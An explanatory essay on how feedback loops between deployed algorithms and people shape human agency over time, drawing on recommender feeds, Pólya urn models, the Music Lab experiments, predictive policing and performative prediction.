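# How Feedback Loops in Deployed Algorithms Shape Human Agency in the Long Run

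## What is a feedback loop between an algorithm and a society, and what is human agency?

A deployed algorithm is an automated system in real use that ranks, recommends, scores, allocates or advises. Examples include the software that orders a video feed, a credit-scoring model, a ride-hailing company's pricing system, a police department's list of people to watch, and an AI assistant that drafts letters. Many of these systems adapt to data about what people do, and people act partly on what the systems produce, so each repeatedly influences the other. Whether this feedback loop leaves people with more or less say over their lives over the years is partly an empirical question and partly a philosophical one, so answering it requires an account of how the loop works and of what having a say means.

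### One turn of a video feed

In a simplified feed with one viewer, the software scores thousands of candidate videos when she opens the app, for instance by the predicted chance that she will watch each one to the end. It places the videos with the highest scores at the top. This is called engagement ranking, which means ordering content by the clicks, replies or viewing time that a model predicts it will attract. The app logs which videos she watches and skips, their positions in the feed, and how many seconds she spends on each. The company periodically retrains the model on these logs so that its predictions fit the new data better. The next time she opens the app, the updated model produces a new ranking, and the cycle repeats.

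Choice architecture is the way options are arranged for a person, including which are offered, in what order, and what happens by default. In the feed, it covers which few of thousands of videos appear, which comes first, and whether another starts automatically. Information flow is who learns what from whom through a system, and when. The company learns within seconds what she watched, but she learns almost nothing about why a video reached her or which ones the ranking left out. A feedback loop is a cycle in which a system's output changes people's behaviour and that behaviour changes the system's later output. The company creates one by retraining the model on her viewing. If it never updated the model or its inputs, the feed could still influence her, but nothing she did would alter the feed.

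Some arithmetic shows what a loop can do. Suppose that the feed starts with half cooking videos and half boxing videos, that she finishes 60% of the cooking and 50% of the boxing, and that each retraining sets the next mix in proportion to the videos she finished. If *s* is cooking's share of the feed, its share after the next retraining is

0.6*s* / (0.6*s* + 0.5(1 − *s*)).

The ratio of cooking to boxing therefore grows by a factor of 1.2 with each retraining. Cooking fills 71% of the feed after five retrainings, 86% after ten and 97% after twenty, although her tastes have not changed and she would still finish half of any boxing videos she was shown. This is a reinforcing loop, which means it enlarges a deviation.

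Now suppose the viewer tires of cooking as it takes up more of her feed. The percentage of cooking videos she finishes is 80 minus 0.4 for every percentage point of cooking in the feed. She still finishes 60% of them when cooking is half the feed, but only 44% when it is 90%, which is less than for boxing. Cooking's share of the feed grows when it is below 75% and shrinks when it is above, so it settles at 75%. A loop that reduces deviations like this is called a balancing loop. The retraining rule is the same in both cases, and only the viewer's response differs.

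*Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops* (Matias and Wright, 2022) describes two faster examples from finance. In 2010 investors lost billions of dollars within minutes in a "flash crash", a spiral in which rapid selling prompts trading algorithms to sell too. Stock-market authorities have introduced "circuit breakers", rules that limit or halt trading when signs of such a spiral appear. A falling price triggers the halt, which interrupts the fall, so the rule is a balancing loop that regulators added on purpose.

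The cooking-and-boxing model leaves out what the viewer thinks, which is the subject of much of the public worry about feeds. *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) proposes a fuller loop with three variables: what users engage with, what the system shows them, and what they think. People engage more with some kinds of content, the recommender shows them more of those kinds, their beliefs and preferences drift towards what they see, and they become even more selective. The algorithm directly controls only the step from engagement to what appears on the screen, while human psychology and the rest of society govern the other two steps.

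Stray and colleagues found support for each step of the loop in at least some setting, but the evidence for the complete loop was thin when they wrote. For example, automated accounts that play one type of video on YouTube or TikTok tend to receive more of it, and time spent with Fox News has a modest effect on voting. But the effects were often small or dependent on context, and researchers had measured the three variables so differently that nobody could combine the results to trace the whole loop. The averages may also hide large effects on a few people, or slow effects that build up from recurring themes. Such a loop would also have limits, because a variety rule in the recommender can cap how uniform the feed becomes, people have limited time, and friends and family influence them too.

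### Why these properties are structural

Choice architecture, information flow and feedback loops are structural in the sense that they outlast individual recommendations. A video recommendation lasts a few seconds, but the default that starts the next video, the logging of viewing time and the rule for retraining stay in place across millions of recommendations. They would remain even if every video in the feed were replaced.

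The distinction matters when looking for harm, because a sequence of recommendations can narrow what a viewer sees even when no single one is bad. In the cooking example, the viewer had at least an even chance of finishing each recommended video. Matias and Wright make a related criticism of the usual test for unfair algorithms, which checks whether errors fall more heavily on one group. In 2014, Reddit's ranking showed stolen intimate photographs of the actor Jennifer Lawrence to more people as users clicked on them and voted them up. The ranking reflected popularity, as its designers intended, and amplifying stolen photographs of men equally would not have fixed the problem.

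A feedback loop can be structural and still change. Platforms change their algorithms so often that Stray and colleagues cite this as one reason older studies lose their validity, and Lempert's essay *Bezos World Or Levelers* (2019) explores how algorithms with unusual goals and functions might help bring about a different future. The structure also lies partly outside the software. Video producers notice what gets attention and make more of it, which changes the selection available for later rankings.

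### Agency as opportunity and process

Human agency is people's ability to make reasoned choices that have an effect, to judge the results by their own values, and to help shape their society. This idea is based on the capability approach, which the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen pioneered in the 1970s. The approach assesses a person's situation by what she is able to do and be. Income is only a means to those capabilities, and reported happiness is an unreliable measure of them, because people living in deprivation may lower their expectations to cope. For example, a viewer may say she is content with her feed because it is good or because she has stopped expecting anything better.

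A capability is a real opportunity, not just a formal one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a woman who has the right to vote, and nobody would stop her, but the nearest voting station is 200 kilometres away and she has no transport, so her freedom to vote is only formal. Similarly, a user's freedom to turn off personalised ranking is largely formal if the setting is four menus deep and she has never heard of it.

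In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, Sen (2005) distinguishes the opportunity aspect of freedom, which is whether a person can do what she wants, from the process aspect, which is whether the decision is her own. He imagines a woman, Natasha, who decides after some thought to go out for the evening. If the authorities force her to stay in, she loses the opportunity to do what she wants. If they order her to go out, she does what she had planned, but they still violate her freedom because the decision is no longer hers. Similarly, house arrest violates the freedom even of someone who would have stayed home anyway.

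Sen argues that capability is a good measure of opportunity but cannot deal adequately with process. For example, women tend to live longer than men when both receive equal care, so a planner concerned only with equal capability for a long life could argue for giving men more care for the same illnesses. Sen thinks fairness in the process can override that argument. An account of agency built on his work therefore needs both capability and a separate concern for how decisions are made.

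One consequence is that a platform's logs alone cannot show how much agency its users have, because they record what people did and not what they could have done. Sen compares Gandhi on a hunger strike with the victim of a famine. Both go without food, but only Gandhi could have eaten. Two viewers with identical histories may differ just as much, if one picked each video and the other let the default run. Logs also cannot show whether a user whose preferences stayed the same has lost an opportunity. Stray and colleagues ask what the problem would be if users were not influenced by what they see. On Sen's terms, there might still be one. The viewer whose feed became 97% cooking never changed her mind about boxing, but she lost an opportunity if the feed was her only practical way of finding it. If she had a search box at hand, she lost very little.

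Having more options does not always give a person more agency. A choice between two equally good brands of washing liquid adds almost nothing to anyone's life. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Rights*, Sen (2004) argues that a freedom can ground a human right only if it is especially important and society can influence it. A similar test makes sense for agency. But Sen declines to fix a list of the capabilities that matter, because he thinks the public should debate the question rather than leave it to theorists alone.

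### Personal and collective agency

Personal agency is a person's ability to direct her own life, and collective agency is people's ability to decide together the terms on which they live. One can exist without the other. For example, every user of a video service might have excellent controls over her own feed while nobody outside the company has any say over what the service shows to children by default.

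*Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) similarly distinguishes two kinds of oversight. A "human in the loop" is an operator, such as a pilot monitoring an autopilot, who can correct the machine and answer for its mistakes. This works when everyone agrees on the goal, such as landing a plane safely. But people disagree about how a news ranking should treat political opinion, or how far a driverless car should protect its passengers at the expense of pedestrians, and an expert operator cannot settle these questions for them. Rahwan argues that society as a whole has to decide which values the system serves and who bears the burdens, much as citizens can replace the people who run their government without taking part in its details.

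From all this come three questions to put to any finding about a deployed algorithm:

- Which options remain open?
- Can people still use them?
- Can they change the system?

The answers can differ. Someone who has let an assistant write her letters for years is free to write one herself, but she may have lost the skill. A city may keep the power to abolish a scoring system but take years to use it.

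### Six patterns, and the difficulty of predicting them

Chicago's police used a predictive list, the Strategic Subjects List, that gave priority to people who already had more contact with the police. Each patrol produced new records of whom officers had met, the software used these records to update the list, and officers who followed the list returned to communities they already policed heavily. Wilmer Catalan-Ramirez, who had no criminal record, entered the system after he was injured in a drive-by shooting. He did not know he was in it when immigration agents detained him in 2017. The city ended the programme in 2020, after years of lawsuits, critical research and public pressure.

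Matias and Wright, who recount the case in their review for the US Social Science Research Council, sort common outcomes of human-algorithm feedback into six patterns.

| Pattern | What happens | Example in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing | Personalised output makes a person's behaviour more consistent with her past | Predictive keyboards that adapt to a writer and make her language less creative |
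| Herding | Signals of popularity draw more people to what is already popular | The stolen photographs on Reddit |
| Suppressing | A system learns to hide opportunities or a minority's interests | Job and housing advertisements that reach fewer women and people of colour |
| Clustering | A system treats strangers who behave alike as a group | Hate groups that grow; patients with the same illness who find one another |
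| Dividing | Groups become more separate and more hostile | Political polarisation, in which the algorithms' share is hard to isolate |
| Optimizing | Prices and prompts steer people towards what benefits someone else | Uber's prompts to drivers to take fewer breaks |

Matias and Wright use "reinforcing" more narrowly than the general term "reinforcing loop", which also covers herding because herding enlarges deviations. Their labels describe results rather than mechanisms, and they concede that nobody fully understands how the patterns arise. Not all of the patterns are harmful. For example, herding helped the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020 spread, as rankings promoted the movement's hashtags, journalists responded to the attention, and more people turned out and posted.

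Nobody can yet say in advance which pattern a system will produce, because the algorithm changes as its surroundings change, and people respond to each change. When Instagram restricted searches for material promoting self-harm and eating disorders in 2012, the promoters adapted, and their material gained popularity. A simulation can test a recommender before release, but the test's accuracy depends on how closely the simulated users resemble real ones. Matias and Wright also cite a group of scientists who wrote in 2021 that it was impossible to tell whether a given algorithm would help or hinder the spread of misinformation.

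In March 2022, some scholars went further and doubted that general knowledge of this kind is attainable at all. Others argue that human prejudice is the part of the loop that is harder to change, so giving algorithms more power might be the better hope for ending discrimination. The doubt about general knowledge applies most strongly to general laws, and some narrower questions have been answered. In one field experiment, a Reddit community found ways to keep the site's ranking from promoting harmful content without changing the software.

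### What counts as the long run

An effect is long-run if it lasts for years or if it survives the removal of its cause. These are separate tests. Suppose the company behind the cooking feed resets the mix to half and half after five years. If the viewer goes straight back to finishing half of the boxing videos, the narrowing lasted for years but needed the loop to keep running. If she has lost her interest in boxing by then, or the boxing channels have closed for lack of an audience, the reset does not restore what was there before. This failure to return is called hysteresis. It differs from path dependence, in which the final outcome depends on early events or starting conditions.

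Societies may show something similar. Rahwan suggests that new technology can change, perhaps irreversibly, what people find acceptable. He illustrates this with the shift in privacy norms once smartphones and the internet became useful enough, but offers no measurement. Stray and colleagues leave open how far people can change before a loop settles, and whether settling takes one turn or many. Following users for years can show that an effect persists, but testing whether it would outlast the algorithm requires switching the algorithm off.

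## How can a small difference in design lead to a different long-run outcome?

In the first version of the cooking-and-boxing feed, cooking always took over, whatever the starting mix, because the viewer finished more of it. Many items in a ranking are more evenly matched. When two songs or two news outlets are about equally good, whichever happens to get ahead gains exposure, which helps it stay ahead. The outcome can then depend on early accidents, an effect called path dependence. It can also depend on how strongly the ranking responds to those accidents, which is a design decision.

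### The Pólya urn

The Pólya urn is a simple model of path dependence. An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another ball of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely.

The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of red on the next draw is 2/3, and a second red raises it to 3/4. Later balls change the red share less because the urn is fuller, so the share settles down. The first draw moves it from 50% to either 67% or 33%, while the thousandth moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

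*A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) explains that the red share always converges, but its limit is random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. This is because the probability of a series of draws depends only on how many draws of each color it contains, not on their order. Red, red, black has a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and black, red, red has the same probability, 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12. Adding the probabilities of all the possible orders gives each number of reds the same total. When the urn has grown to 100 balls, it is as likely to contain 3 red balls as 50 or 97.

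Nobody can predict the final share before the first draw, but it becomes much easier to predict after the first few. If the first ball is red, red has a 75% chance of ending up in the majority. If eight of the first ten are red, the chance is about 97%.

A person who sees only the list of draws also cannot tell whether the urn's mix changed along the way. If the red share is heading for 70%, the draws have the same statistical pattern as draws from an urn that was 70% red from the start and never changed. Similarly, a company reading its click logs may be unable to tell whether an option's 70% share reflects what people wanted all along or which option happened to be clicked first.

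A small change to the rule of Pólya's urn leads to a very different long-run outcome. In a variant by Bernard Friedman, each draw adds some balls of the colour drawn and a smaller number of the other colour. Even if the numbers are 1,000 and 1, the red share always converges to one half. The colour that is ahead is drawn more often, so the single extra ball usually goes to the colour that is behind, which creates a weak pull towards one half. Pólya's urn has no such pull, so the chance results of early draws have a permanent effect on the red share.

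The pull toward an even split can be too weak to matter. If each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn color and 1 of the other, a standard approximation shows that the number of draws must grow by a factor of more than 10^150 to halve the remaining distance to an even split. If each draw adds 9 and 1, the factor is 32. The speed of a balancing loop therefore matters as much as its existence, since a guarantee of eventual balance is little use if balance takes too long to arrive. Researchers have also used urns to model police patrols whose records determine where later patrols are sent.

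### Increasing returns

The economist W. Brian Arthur applied this kind of reasoning to markets. An option has increasing returns if it becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) gives the example of electric cars. Each purchase strengthens the case for building charging stations, which make electric cars more useful to the next buyer. The revenue also pays for better technology and lowers the cost of each car. Online services have increasing returns too when people join them because their friends already use them.

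Arthur's working paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) identified four properties of such markets. The overall result may be inefficient even if every individual chooses rationally. Market shares can become locked in, so ordinary policies, which adjust incentives at the margin, cannot always shift them. Knowing supply and demand is not enough to predict which technology will win. Small events can determine the path the market takes, instead of averaging out as they would in a long series of coin tosses.

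Economists were slow to accept this. Four top journals rejected Arthur (1989), *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, over six years, according to the Santa Fe Institute's profile *W. Brian Arthur*. The published version adds that expectations can make lock-in worse. If people expect a technology to win, they have a reason to choose it now, which helps it win.

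The claim about inefficiency is the most disputed. IIASA, the Austrian research institute where Arthur developed the idea, illustrates it with the QWERTY keyboard and VHS, the videotape format that beat a technically better rival, Beta. Other economists reject the videotape example. They accept that history affects markets, but argue that a market gets permanently stuck with a mistake only under restrictive conditions that real buyers and sellers are likely to overcome.

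Path dependence can also occur when the losing option is no better than the winning one. If the two are equally good, nobody has made a mistake, but a few early choosers have still decided for everyone who comes later. This reduces collective agency even when it doesn't reduce efficiency, and the loss is larger if the latecomers would have preferred to choose differently.

### An illustration with one design parameter

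The following model is an illustration and does not describe any real platform's ranking. Two items compete for attention over a series of rounds. If an item has share *x* in one round, its share in the next is

*x*^*a* / (*x*^*a* + (1 − *x*)^*a*).

The parameter *a* sets how steeply the ranking rewards popularity. Each round raises the ratio between the two items' shares to the power *a*. For example, an item that starts at 55% has 1.22 times its rival's share. If *a* is 2, the ratio is squared every round and becomes 1.49, then 2.23, 4.98 and 24.8.

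| *a* | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 59.9% | 69.1% | 83.3% | 96.1% |
| 2 | 45% | 40.1% | 30.9% | 16.7% | 3.9% |
| 1 | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 52.5% | 51.3% | 50.6% | 50.3% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 75.0% | 63.4% | 56.8% | 53.4% |

A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a system reaches the same long-run state. When *a* is 2, there are two basins. An item that starts above 50% ends up with everything and one that starts below 50% ends up with nothing, so starting at 51% instead of 49% reverses the outcome. When *a* is 0.5, there is only one basin, because both items end up with half as long as each starts with some share. When *a* is exactly 1, shares don't change, so an early chance lead stays the same size.

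The designer who sets *a* therefore determines which long-run outcomes are possible. The starting point affects which one occurs only if more than one is possible.

A small change in *a* can be enough. Compare 0.9 with 1.1, again starting from 55%. After one round, the item has 54.5% under the first setting and 55.5% under the second. A company that tested both settings for one round would find a difference of one percentage point and might reasonably conclude that the choice hardly mattered. After 29 rounds, the item has 50.2% under the first setting and 96% under the second.

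The shares in this model change without randomness, but Gottfried and Grosskinsky describe a version in which customers arrive one at a time and are more likely to choose what earlier customers chose. An option's probability of being chosen is proportional to its number of past customers raised to a power, which plays the role of *a*. If the power is above 1, one option eventually wins every new customer, and which one depends on chance. If it is exactly 1, the model is the Pólya urn. If it is below 1, the options end up with equal shares regardless of how they started.

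Chance matters mostly while the market is young. Suppose the power is 2 and, of the first 10,000 customers, 5,058 have chosen one option and 4,942 the other. The leader is ahead by just over one percentage point, but a formula that Gottfried and Grosskinsky review gives it about a 98% chance of taking the whole future market. Making one option intrinsically more attractive improves its chances, but it can still lose if the power is above 1.

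The share rule can also show hysteresis, meaning that an effect remains after its cause is removed. Suppose that *a* is 1 and an item has a steady 55% share. The company raises *a* to 2 for four rounds, and the item's share climbs to 96%. When the company sets *a* back to 1, the item stays at 96%, because no share changes at that setting. To return the item to 55%, the company would have to lower *a* below 1, for instance by holding it at 0.5 for four rounds.

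Even that fails if the losing item has disappeared, like the boxing channels that closed, because its share is then zero and no value of *a* brings it back. People's skills may behave similarly, with one basin where a person practises a task and stays good at it, and another where she delegates the task and loses the ability.

### The Music Lab experiments

Nobody can rerun a real hit song's release to check whether it would have succeeded with different first listeners. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) got around this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by running several copies of the same small market at once.

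The website Music Lab offered 48 songs by bands that were almost unknown. It attracted 14,341 participants, most of them through an American website popular with teenagers. Visitors chose songs to listen to, rated them from one to five stars, and could then download them for free. The site randomly assigned a fifth of the visitors to an independent group that saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the rest among eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Because the worlds had the same songs, download counts that started at zero, and interchangeable audiences, any lasting difference between them had to come from the way events unfolded.

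The researchers ran this experiment twice. In the first experiment, with 7,149 participants, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, with 7,192, they appeared in a single column, and in the eight worlds the site sorted them by downloads, with the most downloaded song at the top. This very simple ranking algorithm creates a feedback loop, because downloads determine the order of the songs, which influences later downloads. In both experiments, each world had about 700 participants and the independent group had about 1,400.

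In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. Success was also less predictable, in that a song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment.

Better songs still did better on average. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group, so "better" here means more appealing to this particular audience. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. The researchers suggest that experts are poor at picking hits because, once people respond to each other's choices, no amount of knowledge about the songs or the audience is enough to predict a song's success in a particular world.

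Random assignment within each experiment gives good evidence that the download counts caused these differences. The comparison between the two experiments is weaker because the participants came from different parts of the recruiting website, and 36% were female in the first experiment compared with 74% in the second. Salganik and colleagues doubt that this had much effect, but the sorted list is still only the probable cause of the stronger results. The download counts were also small. The eight worlds in the first experiment recorded 6,626 downloads in total, or about 17 per song in each world. But the measures of inequality and unpredictability were fairly stable as more people took part, and a repeat with 2,930 participants from a different population gave similar results.

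The counts seem to have worked mainly by directing attention. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed the data by treating the decision to try a song and the decision to download it as separate steps. It found that people used the counts as hints about what was worth hearing, but that once they were listening, the counts had no important effect on whether they downloaded the song. If this is right, participants still judged the songs for themselves, but earlier visitors influenced which songs they judged. Every song remained available, so the loss of opportunity was mild, but few people explored, and the median participant listened to only one song.

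In a later experiment with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts (2008, *Leading the Herd Astray*) inverted the songs' true popularity for some participants, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The best songs recovered in the long run, however, so the false ranking did not become real for the market as a whole. The inversion also weakened the link between a song's appeal and its success, and people downloaded fewer songs overall.

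This experiment is closer to a test of hysteresis than the 2006 experiments were, because a false ranking is a disturbance that a system with a single basin would eventually correct. The best songs recovered, which suggests that strong appeal can overcome a false ranking. For the other songs, the experiment was too short to distinguish a lasting change from a slow recovery. Music Lab also differed from a real music market, where people come back, talk to their friends and see advertising. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger in a real market.

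### Why most loops stop short of the extremes

The main objection to simple loop models is that they predict more extreme outcomes than we see. *Communicative Feedback Loops in the Digital Society* (Trilling, 2024) points out that typical models of filter bubbles and echo chambers, when extrapolated, lead to full radicalisation within a short time. The relevant technologies have existed for years, but full radicalisation has not become widespread. The share rule has the same weakness. With *a* at 2, it produces a near monopoly in four rounds, and few real markets for attention behave that way.

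Trilling does not deny that the loops exist, but gives three reasons why they may stop early. First, balancing loops operate alongside them, as they did for the viewer who tired of cooking. Designers also add randomness or limit how much of a page is personalised, because users dislike recommendations that are too similar. Second, the effects level off. The first article someone reads on an issue may change her mind considerably, while the fiftieth adds little. Third, other influences reach people from outside the loop.

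These replies are plausible, and the damping can be seen in practice, but Trilling goes further by proposing that a reinforcing relationship will break or reverse once it leads to extreme outcomes. This hypothesis still needs to be tested. Trilling acknowledges that loops sometimes run out of control, and mentions the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar and the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, both of which researchers have linked to social media dynamics. Such cases are a poor guide to how loops typically behave.

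The objection also leaves path dependence largely intact, because a system can avoid the extremes and still have more than one basin. Suppose the ranking keeps *a* at 2 but reserves part of the exposure and splits it evenly between the two items. The leader ends up at about 95% if the ranking reserves 10%, and about 82% if it reserves 30%, instead of 100%. Neither item has a monopoly in these cases, but whichever was ahead at the start stays ahead permanently. The two basins merge into one only when the ranking reserves at least half of the exposure. The Music Lab worlds looked somewhat like the intermediate cases, as their inequality levelled off while their charts remained different.

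The long-run outcome therefore depends on the kind of damping a system has. Saturation limits how large an effect can grow but does not reverse it. By contrast, the boredom of the viewer who tired of cooking brought her feed to 75% cooking from any mix that contained both subjects, which left a single basin. Independent-minded users can have a similar effect. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how most people may follow the crowd while a substantial minority choose what they think is best. The minority's choices give others a reason to choose the same option, so a better option can climb from a small share into the lead. This requires enough people to try the less popular option, which the Music Lab counts discouraged.

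A field experiment by Muchnik and colleagues suggests that users of a single website can correct an unfair penalty but add to an unfair advantage. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* recounts how they took more than 100,000 comments on a site similar to Reddit and randomly gave some a false upvote and others a false downvote as soon as they appeared. Comments with a false upvote attracted more upvotes than untouched comments did. Comments with a false downvote attracted more downvotes but even more upvotes, and ended up with scores no lower than those of untouched comments.

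## What happens when an algorithm's decisions produce the data it learns from?

In the Pólya urn, each draw adds to the contents that determine the next draw. Predictive policing can work similarly. Software uses records of past crime to forecast where crime will happen, the police send patrols to those places, and the patrols record offences that nobody would have recorded if the officers had been elsewhere. These records are then added to the data for the next forecast.

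*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes discovered incidents, which officers observe on patrol, from reported incidents, which residents bring to the police. Only discovered incidents depend directly on where the software sent the officers.

### Two districts and one patrol

In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated this loop with PredPol, a forecasting program used by police in Los Angeles and other American cities. PredPol treats crimes like earthquakes, so each recorded incident temporarily raises the crime rate it predicts for the same area. Lum and Isaac gave it Oakland's historical crime records and used public health data to simulate a population of likely drug users. According to Ensign and colleagues, PredPol's forecasts in the simulation moved far from the true crime rate, and it repeatedly sent officers back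 to the same neighbourhoods.

Ensign and colleagues used an urn model to explain why. Red balls stand for recorded incidents in district A and black balls for those in district B. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back, and patrols the matching district. If she sees a crime there, she adds a ball of the same colour. The model favours the software by assuming that officers discover crime at its true rate in both districts.

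If the two districts have the same crime rate, this is a slower version of the Pólya urn. The long-run share of patrols is random, and its probable range depends only on the starting records. If A starts with 60 recorded incidents and B with 40, A's share will usually end up between 50% and 70%. The software's estimates will not converge on equal crime rates, however long the patrols continue.

If the crime rates differ even slightly, the patrols eventually concentrate in one district. With rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, a proportional allocation would give B 52% of the patrols, but B's share tends towards 100%. This could take a very long time, because by a standard approximation B's records must grow about 2,000-fold to double the ratio of B's records to A's. Over any realistic period, the starting records would therefore affect the allocation more than this drift would. The patrols concentrate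 faster when the crime rates are further apart or the software discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days in two areas of Oakland with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and their model discarded 1% of the records each round. A proportional allocation would have given the first area 57% of the patrols, but the model converged on sending it all of them.

Reported incidents weaken the loop considerably. If they count as much as discovered ones, the urn formula gives the first area about 60% of the patrols. The danger is therefore greatest for offences that the police mostly find themselves.

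Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction that filters the data and leaves the software unchanged. The police discard each discovered incident with a probability equal to the share of patrols that went to its district. Suppose that districts A and B have equal crime rates but A gets 90% of the patrols. Officers find nine times as many incidents in A, but the police keep 10% of A's incidents and 90% of B's, so both districts add the same number of records. In year-long simulations, PredPol's forecasts varied widely from run to run without the filter but fluctuated around the correct ratio with it.

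The filter can't remove every bias. If officers record an offence in one district that they would overlook in the other, the records that pass the filter still reflect that difference. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real crime reports are noisy and vary by area, and that their solution might fail under those conditions.

### Predictive policing in 2025 and 2026

Chicago ended its list of people to watch in 2020, but police elsewhere still use predictive systems. In England, Avon and Somerset Police built at least 23 models to predict outcomes including burglaries, missing people and victims of domestic abuse. The blog post *Predictive Policing*, which summarises an investigation by WIRED and Liberty Investigates, reports that one burglary model was less than 10% accurate over three years. Outside auditors could not find the source code or the list of variables. The force had judged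 its child exploitation models unfit for use and stopped using them in 2023, but kept no record of the reasons. Exame's *Polícia do Reino Unido desenvolve ferramenta de IA para prever crimes* (2026) attributes the unreliable results partly to poor data.

New policing projects continue to start. 24 Канал's *Камери, алгоритми й поліція* reports that the British government launched a national centre for police AI in June 2026, with £75 million over three years. It also describes a pilot in Sarasota, Florida, that began in February 2026 and uses crime forecasts to help place patrols in real time.

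Other systems select people for officers to stop. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a US Border Patrol program that scans licence-plate data and flags drivers whose routes look suspicious. A September 2026 post on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page cites a 404 Media report that Border Patrol units also analyse Americans' financial activity, and that local police then stop drivers whom nobody suspects of a specific crime. If the agency retrains its software on the results of these stops, the software will learn only about the drivers it selected.

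Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned software that uses only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover forecasts about places, so it would not stop the loop between the two districts.

The recent reports show that the police still use these systems and that some of them predict badly, but they don't show a runaway loop. The evidence for runaway loops still comes mainly from mathematics and simulation. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* also points out that crime is not randomly distributed, so software may send officers back to the same streets because more crime happens there. To tell whether a feedback loop or a higher crime rate is responsible, a police force would need data that do not depend on its own patrols.

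### Predictions that change what happens

In the urn model, patrols change the records but not the amount of crime. Other predictions change the outcome itself, which is called performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy it described. A prediction can help make itself true, as when a platform predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently. It can also undermine itself, as when an app predicts light traffic on a road and drivers switch to it, causing traffic to build up.

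Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought this idea into machine learning. Let θ stand for a model's settings. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution, whichever model is in use. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with *D*(θ), the distribution that results from deploying the model with settings θ. This allows two definitions of a good model:

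- A model is **stable** if no other model has a lower average error on the data that it produces. Retraining on those data returns the same model.
- A model is **optimal** if it has the lowest average error when each possible model is tested on the data that it would itself produce.

A numerical version of an example by Perdomo and colleagues shows the difference. Two groups of students, equal in size, take a course. Without any predictions, 70% of the first group and 30% of the second would pass. Teachers see the predictions and encourage the students whom the model expects to pass, which moves each group's pass rate from this baseline by a fifth of the gap between its prediction and 50%. The rate rises if the prediction is above 50% and falls if it is below. If the model predicts 70% for the first group, 74% pass. The school retrains the model to predict 74%, and 74.8% pass. With further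 retraining, the prediction and the pass rate both settle at 75% for the first group and 25% for the second.

This model is stable but not optimal. A model that predicts 83% and 17% would lead to pass rates of 77% and 23%. Its predictions are too extreme, but its average squared error is lower (0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model) because outcomes further from an even chance are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call moving people towards more predictable outcomes "steering", to distinguish it from learning, which fits the model to people as they are.

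Neither definition depends on what is good for the students, and "optimal" refers only to the size of the prediction error. In the second group, 30% would pass without predictions, compared with 25% under the stable model and 23% under the optimal one.

Stability is easy to check, because the school only has to retrain the model and see whether it changes. But the check uses data that the model helped to produce, so it can't show how students would have done under another model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where nothing a person hears challenges her beliefs. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close under certain conditions, including that predictions have only weak effects. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a stable model can be the worst one to deploy, even when those effects are small.

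### When repeated retraining settles down

In the course example, each retraining reduced the distance to the stable prediction to a fifth of what it had been. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If two models differ by some distance, one round of retraining multiplies that distance by at most

εβ/γ.

Here ε is how far the data shift when the model's settings change by one unit. β is how much a shift in the data changes the slope of the error, which determines where retraining moves the settings. γ is how sharply the error curves upwards around its lowest point. When γ is high, retraining on shifted data moves the settings less.

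Repeated retraining converges on a single stable model from any starting point if people respond weakly enough to the model compared with how firmly the data determine it. This holds when εβ/γ is below 1. When the ratio is 0.5, each round at least halves the remaining distance to the stable model, so ten rounds reduce it to less than a thousandth of its initial value.

Decisions based on a cutoff can break this condition. Suppose a school helps students whose predicted chance of graduating is 50% or less, everyone who gets help graduates, and everyone else drops out. If the model predicts 0% for every student, they all get help and graduate. After retraining, the model predicts 100%, so nobody gets help and nobody graduates. The next model predicts 0% again, and the predictions alternate forever. Real effects are less extreme, but *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*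 (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence of a jump in graduation rates at such a cutoff in Wisconsin's public schools.

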